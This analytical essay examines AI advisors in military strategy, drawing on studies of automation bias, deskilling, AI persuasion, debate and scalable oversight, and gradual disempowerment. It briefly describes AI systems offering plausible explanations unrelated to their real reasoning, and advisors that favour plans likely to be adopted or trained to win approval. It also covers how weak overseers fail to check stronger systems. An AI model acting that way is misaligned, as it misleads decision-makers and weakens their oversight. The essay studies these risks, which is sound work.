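*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. In most of the ten rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

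People changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. With AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those with the strongest background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding. If knowing a little about AI causes people to trust it more, a one-day course could leave officers more trusting than no course. But nobody assigned people to learn about AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways.

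Participants in the 2022 experiment identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5 in practice, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested source, so people may have changed many of their answers out of sensible deference rather than bias.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original experiment. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the adjusted chance that a participant switched to its answer was 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets. These figures understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because some participants had already chosen the same wrong answer and could not switch to it, but even twice the public's rate would be well below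 60%.

Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the source was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the public. This is encouraging for military education, but the cadets differed from the public in many ways besides their training. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the public, and took the test three years later, when AI was much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but acknowledge they can't prove the training was responsible.

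The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the participant had already given the right answer and kept it. It was supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44% of those rounds, would have had about 519 AI trials in total, and the analysis contains 516. The study's evidence on correct advice is therefore less useful than its evidence on wrong advice.

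It also leaves out failing to act because the machine gave no warning, a form of automation bias that may matter more in strategy. Every participant knew there was an aircraft to identify, but nothing prompted the student strategists who overlooked Taiwan to consider it.

### Experienced doctors without their AI

Four Polish clinics provided unusually direct evidence of how relying on advice affects experts. Late in 2021 they began using AI software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The software was on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The study left out each clinic's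 first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the software.

Before AI was introduced, doctors performing colonoscopies found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so they had learned the skill before they began using the software.

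The result has several weaknesses. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients before and after differed, and that Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, which strongly affects what they find. The fall in the average number of adenomas per examination wasn't statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

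It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. After the software arrived, they still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it, and three months is a short time for someone with 28 years' experience to forget how to recognize a growth. They may have looked less carefully because they were used to the software marking growths for them. Romańczyk, who led the research with Budzyń, told Rogelberg (2025) of Fortune that he suspected over-reliance was part of the explanation. Zhou mentions another study in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when they used such software. If the cause was a habit of attention, a few weeks without AI might reverse it, whereas a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Romańczyk and Budzyń's study didn't follow the doctors long enough to distinguish between the two.

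Patients may still have been better off when doctors used the software. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomized trials, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. But Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some such trials may exaggerate the benefit, because using AI had already made doctors worse without it. The same problem could mislead a defence ministry. Suppose a staff makes 75 of 100 decisions correctly with its advisor and 60 without it. If the staff's unaided score falls to 50, the advisor appears to add 25 correct decisions instead of 15, even though the staff still makes only 75 correct decisions with it.

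### Learning with the answers at hand

In a randomized experiment, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. One group practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another with a version that used teacher-designed hints and avoided giving away the answer, and a third with only their books and notes. All three then took an exam without help.

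Compared with students who had no AI, those who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Those who used the tutor version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam. The tutor's hints mostly prevented the harm but didn't produce a clear lasting gain.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar result among adults. The study randomly assigned 52 mostly junior software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group did not finish the task significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to score better than those who had it write the code, although participants chose how to use it.

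Both experiments measured learning over a short time, so neither shows what happens over a career. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, offers an account of the longer process, based mainly on software firms. Managers see that AI produces plausible work, decide they need fewer people to produce it, and hire fewer juniors. The firm keeps up its output for years, but fewer people learn how its systems work or gain the experience to repair them. Rohde combines existing research and presents no new data, so the later steps remain a prediction.

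In the military, the loss of skill would start with junior officers, because they learn by doing the work that is easiest to automate, such as gathering data and drafting estimates. Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* makes a similar argument about doctrine, the written principles that guide military operations. Officers learn by working out what doctrine requires in a particular case, but a language model can give them a quick yes or no, and they can then approve a decision without understanding it.

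### What Go players learned from machines

A stronger machine can also make people better, as professional Go players show. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman Go program to estimate the quality of each move. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it improved markedly after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available for training. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and the quality of these moves increased.

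The study is historical, so other changes in professional Go could have contributed to the improvement. A program scored the moves, so players could also have raised their scores by memorizing openings that programs rate highly. Even so, such a large improvement among people who had trained since childhood is hard to reconcile with the idea that powerful machines always weaken human skill.

The difference is probably due to how players used the software. They played official games without it, so they had to make every decision themselves. Afterwards they could compare each move with the program's choice and see what would have followed. Pelrine also learned the tactic he used against KataGo from a program. A leader who asks for a recommendation and signs it doesn't practice making decisions or find out where their own judgment was wrong.

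An automated advisor could serve as a sparring partner in wargames, playing an enemy who behaves differently each week and then showing the losing side where its plan started to fail. No staff college has enough experienced officers to give every student hundreds of such games. The danger is that students would learn to beat the simulation. For example, an officer who trained for a year on the scoring rules of Payne's nuclear games might become very good at winning in ways no government wants.

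### From clinics and classrooms to strategy

Doctors and programmers get far more feedback than strategists do. A laboratory can confirm within days whether a growth is an adenoma, and a programmer can see whether a program runs. This difference makes the results apply better to strategists in some ways and worse in others.

Strategists may have less skill for an advisor to erode, because a minister who has made only a few decisions about war, and never learned which were right, may not have gained much skill from experience. The lack of feedback also makes any loss harder to notice. It took 1,443 colonoscopies to detect a drop of six percentage points. Even if somebody could mark each decision right or wrong, a leader who made ten major decisions a year would need 144 years to supply as many cases.

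People are also poor judges of how AI affects them. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by the research organization METR in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now out of date, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current ones. The developers' mistake is still a good reason not to rely on officers' own opinions about whether they are losing their skills.

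The results probably apply best to parts of strategic work that resemble the tasks in the experiments. Reading satellite pictures is similar to looking for adenomas, and drafting a supply estimate is similar to writing a program, so similar losses of skill are likely in both. Forecasters get frequent scores, so their losses can be measured. Choosing which risks a country should accept is much less like the tasks in these studies.

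### Five remedies

Most proposals for protecting skill concern training. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026), for example, calls for changes in how armies educate commanders. The evidence for particular measures is mostly indirect, and each measure can fail in a way that a staff should watch for.

Recording one's own view before seeing the advice is the easiest measure to adopt. It gives the person practice and leaves something to compare with the recommendation. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, and some still switched to wrong answers, so the measure doesn't eliminate automation bias. Because no group in those experiments saw the advice first, they can't show how much answering first helps. In Noti and Chen's pretrial experiment, people also made their own estimates first, yet those who always saw the advice did worse than the algorithm alone. Recording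 a view takes a few minutes for a simple choice and perhaps days for a campaign plan, and a missile warning leaves no time for it. Some people may also defend a first answer because they wrote it down. If officers' independent views start to resemble the advisor's in wording and structure, the officers are probably consulting it beforehand.

Exercises without the system preserve skill more directly, and whether they are worth the time depends on how often the advisor fails and how much is at stake when it does. After the colonoscopy study, experts called for regular practice without AI, according to The Decoder. But the Polish doctors already did nearly half of their examinations without it, and their detection rate still fell. Working without AI may not be enough unless someone also tells people what they missed. In a clinic, such practice means that doctors miss growths in real patients,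 whereas an army can use exercises, which mainly take time. Organizers should give comparable problems each year and track the unaided scores. If those keep falling, the exercises are too rare or too easy, or the feedback is too vague.

Seeded errors are wrong recommendations that trainers insert to see whether anyone catches them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. This suggests that occasional mistakes keep people alert, but too many would lead officers to reject too much good advice. If an advisor makes 5 mistakes in 100 recommendations and trainers add 5 more, officers would see it as right about 90% of the time instead of 95%, and might trust it less than they should. The errors belong in exercises because somebody might act on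 one during real operations before the trainers could withdraw it. Seeding is failing if officers reject more good advice than before, or if they catch the seeded errors but still miss the advisor's natural ones.

Assigned dissent gives one person the job of arguing against the recommendation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose a form of this called "cognitive red-teaming". The case of the facilitator who noticed that Taiwan was missing supports the idea a little, but an assigned critic without that experience might have noticed nothing. A critic who asks the same model for objections may also share its blind spots. The role takes up an officer's time, but its main drawback is that a persuasive critic can talk a staff out of good advice. Kahn and colleagues describe the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the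 aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A staff should therefore record what happens after each objection. The role is not useful if the critic never changes a decision or defeats good plans as often as bad ones.

Protected junior work reserves some tasks for people who are still learning, even though software could do them faster. The experiments with students and developers give this remedy more direct support than the others have, though only over short periods. A headquarters might have a lieutenant write the logistics estimate for one plan in five, then go through it with a senior officer and compare it with the advisor's version. The lieutenant's estimate will take longer and often be worse, and the review will take up the senior officer's time. Busy commanders will be tempted to cancel the arrangement, and they will see no immediate harm in doing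 so, because a lieutenant who learns too little may not command a large formation for another twenty years. The headquarters needs an earlier measure, such as the lieutenant's unaided estimates at the start and end of each year. If these don't improve, or if the lieutenant can't explain the assumptions in them, the software is probably still doing the work.

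## Deferring to advice that leaders cannot check

An officer who has compared supply routes by hand can explain the assumptions in a supply estimate. But perhaps nobody on the staff can do the same for a campaign plan that an automated advisor chose from millions of alternatives. The leader must then decide whether to follow advice that people cannot check. One argument is that leaders will follow it because those who don't will lose ground to their competitors.

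### The argument from competition

The argument has four premises:

1. The advisor's recommendations are better on average than the leader's own choices.
2. Leaders cannot check the recommendations in time, or cannot check them at all.
3. Organizations that follow such advice anyway gain on rivals that don't.
4. Organizations that fall behind lose influence.

The advisors therefore end up making the decisions, in effect. Presidents and generals still sign the orders, but those who would have insisted on understanding the orders have either stopped insisting or lost the power to choose.

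In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to those that hand over more control, and states that rely on people for defence and economic planning to lose ground to those that rely on machines. They also doubt that people can closely supervise AI work, because there will be too much of it and it will be too fast and complex. In the government they imagine, politicians still officially make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. This can happen without any machine seizing power, because each step can look sensible to the people taking it.

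The first two premises are hard to reconcile. If leaders can't check the advice, it is hard to see how they know it is better than their own judgment. The usual answer is that they can judge it by its results, as a chess player who can't follow an engine's reasoning can still see that it wins. That works for forecasts, where advisors now have published scores. Almost no such record exists for whole strategies, so the first premise, that the advice is better, is still mostly an assumption about future systems.

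### Strategies that look wrong

In 1863 the Union general Ulysses S. Grant planned to take the Confederate city of Vicksburg by marching deep into enemy territory, away from his supply lines, and attacking from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected a disaster but obeyed, and the city fell. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) think advanced advisors will often put commanders in Sherman's position. Hill is the same War College professor who criticized the military's faith in intuition, and Blair is an Army officer.

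Hill and Blair start from game-playing programs that learn by playing against themselves. Such a program isn't limited to what people have already tried, so its best ideas may contradict human experience. Go experts at first took AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol for a mistake. Hill and Blair conclude that the more original a strategy is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand. Asking for an explanation may not help, because the system can produce a plausible story that has little to do with how it reached its recommendation. They compare such an explanation to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents.

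In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano illustrates the resulting choice with an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up everything the system could do that they don't understand.

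Vicksburg is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Hill and Blair picked a reckless-looking plan that worked. A commander needs to know how often such plans from a particular source work. Sherman had some evidence of this because he knew and trusted Grant. Also, all of Hill and Blair's examples of brilliant machine strategies come from games, which have fixed rules and a clear winner.

People can sometimes learn to understand moves that baffled them at first. Professional Go players improved markedly once they could study strong programs, so they came to understand at least some of the programs' moves. This matters for the second premise because advice that leaders cannot check in time is a different problem from advice they can never check. If a staff needs a month to understand a plan, they can check it during a defence review but not during a missile crisis.

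### The best move for someone else

Christopher James Hart's *The Divine Move Paradox & Thinking as a Species* illustrates another risk of following advice one cannot check. A chess player may ask a computer for the best move once in a game. At the critical moment, the computer gives a move that makes no sense to the player. The player makes it anyway, gets lost in the complicated position that follows, and loses. The move was best only for a player who knew how to continue.

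*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that chess engines often recommend sequences of moves that most players cannot carry out. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this problem with teams of two programs. The weaker partner in each team was a version of Maia that imitates players from around the 20th percentile of an online chess site. Before each move, a coin toss decided which partner would make it, and the two could not consult. One team had the powerful engine Leela as its stronger partner, and the other had a program adapted to playing with Maia.

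One adapted program scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, counting a draw as half a win, but its team scored about 66% against Leela's team. In a second format, the stronger partner chose only which type of piece to move, and Maia chose the move. The best adapted program's team scored about 60%, although that program almost never beat Leela on its own. No people played in these experiments, but the results show that the best advice can depend on who has to carry it out.

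A government runs into this when it follows an advisor for part of a plan and then has to continue alone. Say that an opaque plan succeeds 90% of the time if the advisor guides it to the end, but only 30% of the time if the staff has to finish it. A plain plan succeeds 80% of the time with the advisor and 70% without it. If *p* is the chance of losing the advisor partway through, the opaque plan is better when

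$$90 - 60p > 80 - 10p,$$

which means when *p* is below 20%. An advisor that ignores this risk will recommend the opaque plan too often.

Even when the opaque plan is the better choice, the leader should know before approving the first step that doing so means giving up most of the later choices too. If the leader starts to overrule the advisor halfway through, the staff is left in the same position as if the advisor had failed.

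### Whether checking is easier than producing

Barak and Edelman dispute the claim that leaders can't check an advisor's plan. They point out that in computer science, verifying an answer is generally easier than finding it. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes a minute to check. People needed thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can now learn it. A very capable advisor might likewise be able to justify its plan to a much less capable leader.

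This reply works well for many parts of a plan. Finding the best supply route across a continent is hard, but checking that a proposed route has enough fuel and strong enough bridges is fairly easy.

The argument from ease of checking is less convincing for plans that have to survive an opponent's replies. If the enemy has ten possible replies at each of six stages, the plan has to cover a million sequences, and checking a few of them proves little. Hamade and colleagues note that computer scientists believe evaluating such game trees lies outside NP, the class of problems whose correct answers have proofs that are quick to check. The queen sacrifice in Barak and Edelman's example is a plan of this kind. Barak and Edelman doubt that such plans pay off in the real world, but they base this on their argument about limited horizons, not on the ease of checking.

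A further difficulty is that, by Barak and Edelman's own account, nobody can assess a long-term strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it. Undergraduates can trust quantum mechanics partly because experiments have already tested it, but a minister has no such evidence for a ten-year plan.

The minister can still divide the plan into parts that somebody can check sooner. For example, a four-year plan to loosen an alliance between two hostile neighbours might include trade concessions and depend on a forecast that the neighbours will quarrel over a river within six months. Economists can work out whether the concessions are affordable, and everyone will be able to see whether the quarrel happens. The minister can approve the concessions now and make the next stage conditional on the quarrel.

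A leader who checks each step of a plan can still overestimate the chance that the whole plan will work. If a plan needs ten steps to succeed and each has an independent 95% chance, the plan has only a 60% chance. Partial checks can also make a good plan look bad if it makes things worse before it makes them better. In chess, someone who judged a winning queen sacrifice one move later would call it a blunder. The advisor can reduce this problem by stating in advance what losses to expect by each date and what result would mean that the plan had failed. Without such a statement, a leader can't distinguish a planned setback from an unplanned one.

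### Track records and rival advisors

Sherman relied on Grant's record, and a leader could rely on an automated advisor's. But a good record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. An advisor with a 3% chance of causing a disaster on each decision would still get through a hundred decisions without one about 5% of the time. Few governments make a hundred major decisions before the developer replaces the model. The record will also consist mostly of ordinary advice, but the leader needs to know whether to trust a plan unlike any the advisor has proposed before.

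Hill and Blair suggest comparing several independently developed advisors. Artillery crews fire only when separate calculations of the aim agree, and a commander could likewise act on a machine's plan only when the advisors agree. If they disagreed, people would investigate.

Agreement among advisors is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes, as with allies that share a model. If three advisors are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. If three equally accurate advisors share a blind spot that makes all of them wrong on 5% of questions, and their other mistakes are independent, a unanimous answer is right about 94% of the time.

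The comparison with artillery also fails for strategy. There is one correct way to aim a given gun at a given target, but two sound campaigns can look very different, so disagreement needn't mean anyone is wrong. And if only one of the three advisors finds a brilliant, baffling plan, the advisors will disagree and the plan will go to people who can't understand it. The method suits conventional advice much better than the Vicksburg-style plans for which Hill and Blair proposed it.

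Advisors can also argue with each other. In a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person judges which has the better case. This could help with the million sequences in the earlier example. One system proposes a plan, and the other, the critic, needs to name only one enemy reply that would wreck it. The proposer answers that reply, the critic names the next one, and after six exchanges the judge has one sequence to examine.

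According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), if both sides of a debate play optimally, a judge with limited computing power can in theory settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class that includes many questions about who can win a game. In practice, the critic may miss a flaw, and the judge may not recognize which side is winning when the debate ends. The paper cites a 2024 study in which weak language models could judge strong ones under some conditions but failed when the gap in ability was too large.

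*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often weaker AI systems can successfully oversee stronger ones. It uses a rating scale like the one in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 91%. At a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, but only 9.4% of the time in a game called Wargames. Success became rarer as the overseen system got stronger. The overseers were AI systems playing games, so a cabinet's chances could be quite different. But the results give little reason to expect a method that works for debates to work equally well for war plans.

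### Advice that sounds convincing

A leader who can't check a plan may judge it by how convincing the advisor's case is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reasons not to do so. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people who talked with AI systems or human persuaders.

In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation. Every group of human persuaders still changed participants' minds less than the AI systems did.

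| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| People recruited at random online | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The coaching didn't clearly make debaters more persuasive, though it let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

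Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation, accurate or not, predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, explaining 89% of the variation compared with 75%. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

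So a leader who feels convinced by an advisor has learned very little about whether it is right. An officer who objects to the advisor's plan in two careful sentences may also lose to ten paragraphs of plausible detail, even if the officer is correct. Leaders could give the advisor and the critic the same word limit, or have some of the advisor's claims checked before the meeting. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If four of those were false, checking ten at random would catch at least one of the four 73% of the time.

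The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, not ministers with experienced staffs. But knowing more about the issue helped only a little. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed. A more important difference is that Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their systems to persuade, while a government could instruct its advisor to set out both sides. That instruction might not be enough if the developer had trained the model on users' approval, because users may approve of whatever convinces them.

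When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring for public opinion, but a leader may sign an order the same afternoon. It would be more useful for a leader to know how much of the effect is gone after a night's sleep, but nobody measured that.

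### What an hour of checking costs

The third premise, that rivals gain by following unchecked advice, depends on what checking costs. Suppose a recommendation succeeds 80% of the time if the leader follows it immediately. Checking it raises that to 85%, but each hour of delay costs one point. A six-hour check then gives 85 − 6 = 79%, which is worse than not checking. A four-hour check gives 85 − 4 = 81%, which is better. The two are equal at five hours. In general, a check that adds *g* points, takes *t* hours and costs *c* points an hour is worthwhile when

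$$g > c\,t.$$

| Cost of an hour's delay | Longest worthwhile check for a gain of 5 points |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 30 minutes |
| 1 point | 5 hours |
| 0.1 points | about 2 days |
| 0.01 points | about 3 weeks |

A missile warning belongs at or above the top of this table, and a decision about what kind of navy to build belongs near the bottom. Competition gives a government little reason to rush the naval decision.

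Staffs can also reduce the delay that checking causes. If the troops need four hours to load their vehicles whatever the leader decides, a six-hour check delays them by only two hours, and the success rate is 83%. Looking for the worst errors first also helps. If the first two hours of checking produce 3.5 of the 5 points, stopping there gives 81.5%, slightly better than the four-hour check. An organization that checks quickly can therefore beat one that doesn't check at all.

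Rivals can make delay more harmful. If a rival begins acting on unchecked advice and moves faster, each hour of delay might subtract two points instead of one. A four-hour check would then leave 77%, which gives a staff that preferred to understand its plans a reason to stop trying. Its haste then puts the same pressure on the rival. This is the most plausible version of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it is strongest in fast military crises.

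### Crises in which delay helps

In some crises, waiting improves the outcome. An alarming report may turn out to be false, or the opponent may look for a way to back down. If each hour of waiting added half a percentage point, the six-hour check would give 88%, and a leader would benefit from waiting even without checking anything.

President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade six days later. On the first day, several of his advisers had favoured an air strike. One case can't prove that the crisis ended well because of the delay, but it is hard to argue that an instant decision would have been safer.

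Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study that simulated a crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations while they questioned the system's logic. Hill and Blair treat this hesitation as a problem. It would be one if an invasion fleet were about to land, but it could equally have been a benefit if the system had recommended a strike based on doubtful intelligence.

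Deadlines can also make the advice more escalatory, as they seemed to do for GPT-5.2 in Payne's simulated nuclear crises. If other advisors also escalate more under a deadline, leaders will have the least time to check the advice when it is most extreme.

### Agreements to slow down

Two rivals may both prefer a world in which both check. Suppose each succeeds 80% of the time if neither checks. If both spend six hours checking, neither loses by moving second, and each succeeds 85% of the time. If only one checks, it succeeds 79% of the time and the other gains something from moving first. (Both can succeed if, say, both mainly want to avoid a war. In a pure contest for territory, they would have much less to agree about.)

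| | Rival checks | Rival doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| We check | 85% | 79% |
| We don't check, and moving first is worth 7 points | 87% | 80% |
| We don't check, and moving first is worth 3 points | 83% | 80% |

When moving first is worth seven points, each side does better by not checking, whatever the other does. Both end up at 80%, though they would both be at 85% if both checked. Promising to check won't fix this, because each side gains by breaking the promise, so an agreement needs some way to detect or punish cheating. When moving first is worth only three points, a side that expects its rival to check does best by checking too, so reassurance that the rival will check may be enough.

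Cheating is hard to detect because outsiders cannot see how long a president spent questioning an advisor. Troops are easier to see, and an agreement to keep armoured brigades far from a border would add hours to any attack. Both sides could then spend an hour checking advice at less risk, without having to inspect each other's decisions.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that advisors could help rivals agree, mainly about the race to build ever more powerful AI. If the race were dangerous, and governments had trustworthy advisors that shared reliable methods for finding the truth, each government would hear the same warning and know that its rivals had heard it too. The advisors could also suggest ways to verify an agreement.

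This proposal would work best where rivals lack only reassurance. Two governments that both understand that moving first is worth seven points would still be stuck, even though they know exactly why. The proposal also assumes that leaders have good reason to trust the advice, and the argument from competition puts that in doubt. Goldhaber recognizes this and lists the difficulty of validating advice among the reasons for scepticism. Another reason is that AI companies might build advisors that play down the dangers of AI.

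### Does falling behind mean losing influence?

The fourth premise requires a disadvantage large enough, or lasting enough, to remove people from power. Small disadvantages build up slowly. If two economies start at the same size and grow at 2% and 3% a year, the faster one is about 63% larger after fifty years. That is a large gap, but the slower country has many chances to change course in that time. Losing a major war could end those chances much sooner.

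*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* for including feedback that reinforces the trend toward disempowerment but none that resists it. Jedlička argues that people interpret what new technology is doing to them, form movements and fight over it, so the trend is likely to change course or reverse. A government that lost a province by following a plan nobody could explain would have to answer to voters, officers and allies. Its rivals might become more cautious too.

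Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this. They argue that resistance in one part of society will meet pressure from the others, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on influencing laws and public opinion. Jedlička makes a good case that resistance is likely, but doesn't show that it would succeed.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 provides some evidence for each side. The Pentagon gave up an AI system that its forces were using in a war, which a state that cared only about keeping up with its rivals would have been less willing to do. Politics can therefore override competition, and laws that forbid delegating certain decisions may do so too. But the Pentagon switched to other companies' models instead of relying less on AI, and officers had no more time to check the advice than before.

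## Advantages that rest on authority and organization

Some human advantages come from a person's position or the organization around them, so they could survive even if an automated advisor were better at every task. For example, the Pentagon dropped Claude by using the government's power to choose its suppliers, and it didn't have to show that people could do Claude's work better. Such advantages are worth having only if the person's position still lets them affect what happens.

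### Why it matters who announces a strategy

Strategy involves more than solving a puzzle, so a government can't simply give it to whoever solves puzzles best. In *Strategy and the Strategist*, the economist Van den Steen (2013) asks why companies treat strategy as the chief executive's job. He defines a strategy as "the smallest set of (core) choices to optimally guide the other choices". In a war, the decision to defend the south might be such a choice. Once they know this, engineers can work out which bridges to strengthen and logisticians where to store fuel.

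People will align their work with a decision only if they expect it to stand. An engineer who thinks the army will switch to the north next week has little reason to start building bridges in the south. People can commit more credibly to decisions they control, so a leader who commands the troops is more likely to be believed than a clever analyst with the same plan. Van den Steen finds that this control matters only for decisions that are both strategic and controversial, since anyone can announce a plan that everyone already agrees on.

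Suppose an ally has to decide whether to reject an ultimatum. Giving in is worth 0 to the ally. Rejecting it is worth 10 if promised reinforcements arrive and −30 if they don't. If *q* is the chance that they arrive, the ally should reject the ultimatum when

$$10q - 30(1-q) > 0,$$

which means when *q* is above 75%. If the ally thinks that a president adopts 60% of the advisor's plans but keeps 90% of promises made in person, it will stand firm only after the president promises. The plan is the same in both cases.

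Van den Steen also shows that outsiders may propose a strategy they consider second best because people will argue about it less. For example, a plan worth 100 with a 60% chance of adoption has an expected value of 60, while a plan worth 80 with a 90% chance has an expected value of 72. An advisor trained to get its plans carried out has the same reason to recommend the weaker plan. A leader should therefore also ask the advisor which plan it would recommend if adoption were certain.

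Promises matter most when keeping them becomes inconvenient. A month after the president promises an ally reinforcements, the advisor may recommend keeping the troops at home. If the president is known to follow every new recommendation, the promise was only a guess about what the advisor would later recommend. A good advisor would take the president's reputation into account, but the ally can't inspect its calculations and has to judge the president. Firmness can also do harm. The 2016 version of Van den Steen's *Strategy and the Strategist* concludes that a strong belief about a strategic decision the strategist controls may help the strategy succeed, but that strong beliefs about other matters may hurt.

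None of this requires a human to be in control. If a government let software issue orders, its allies would want to know what the software was going to do.

### Gans's model of human and AI strategists

*AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) extends Van den Steen's theory to a hypothetical AI system far more capable than those of 2025. In the paper's model, an organization has several linked decisions to make. Each has a best choice that nobody knows for certain, and the organization gains extra when its choices fit together. A strategist, human or AI, studies one of the decisions and then either makes it or recommends a choice to the manager responsible, who may ignore the recommendation.

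Human and AI strategists can differ in four ways:

- **Cost of investigation.** AI can probably study a decision more cheaply, but a human strategist can use AI for this too.
- **Accuracy of beliefs.** Gans expects AI to be more accurate where data are plentiful, and people to be more accurate where the situation is new or ambiguous.
- **Agreement.** Managers may follow a person more readily because they share experiences and a way of thinking, though clear evidence can win them over to a machine's advice.
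- **Effectiveness of control.** A strategist with formal authority can commit to a decision, and one who only advises cannot.

The effect of control on accuracy follows from a short calculation. Let *a* be the chance that the strategist is right, *m* the chance that the manager is right, and *ρ* the chance that the manager follows the recommendation. A strategist in control is right with probability *a*. A strategist who only advises produces a right decision with probability *ρa* + (1 − *ρ*)*m*. Control therefore adds

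$$(1-\rho)(a-m).$$

The figures below are invented and assume that managers alone are right 70% of the time.

| Available data | AI strategist is right | Managers follow it | Right decisions with advice only | Points added by control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 72% | 30% | 70.6% | 1.4 |
| Some | 85% | 50% | 77.5% | 7.5 |
| Plenty | 95% | 95% | 93.75% | 1.25 |

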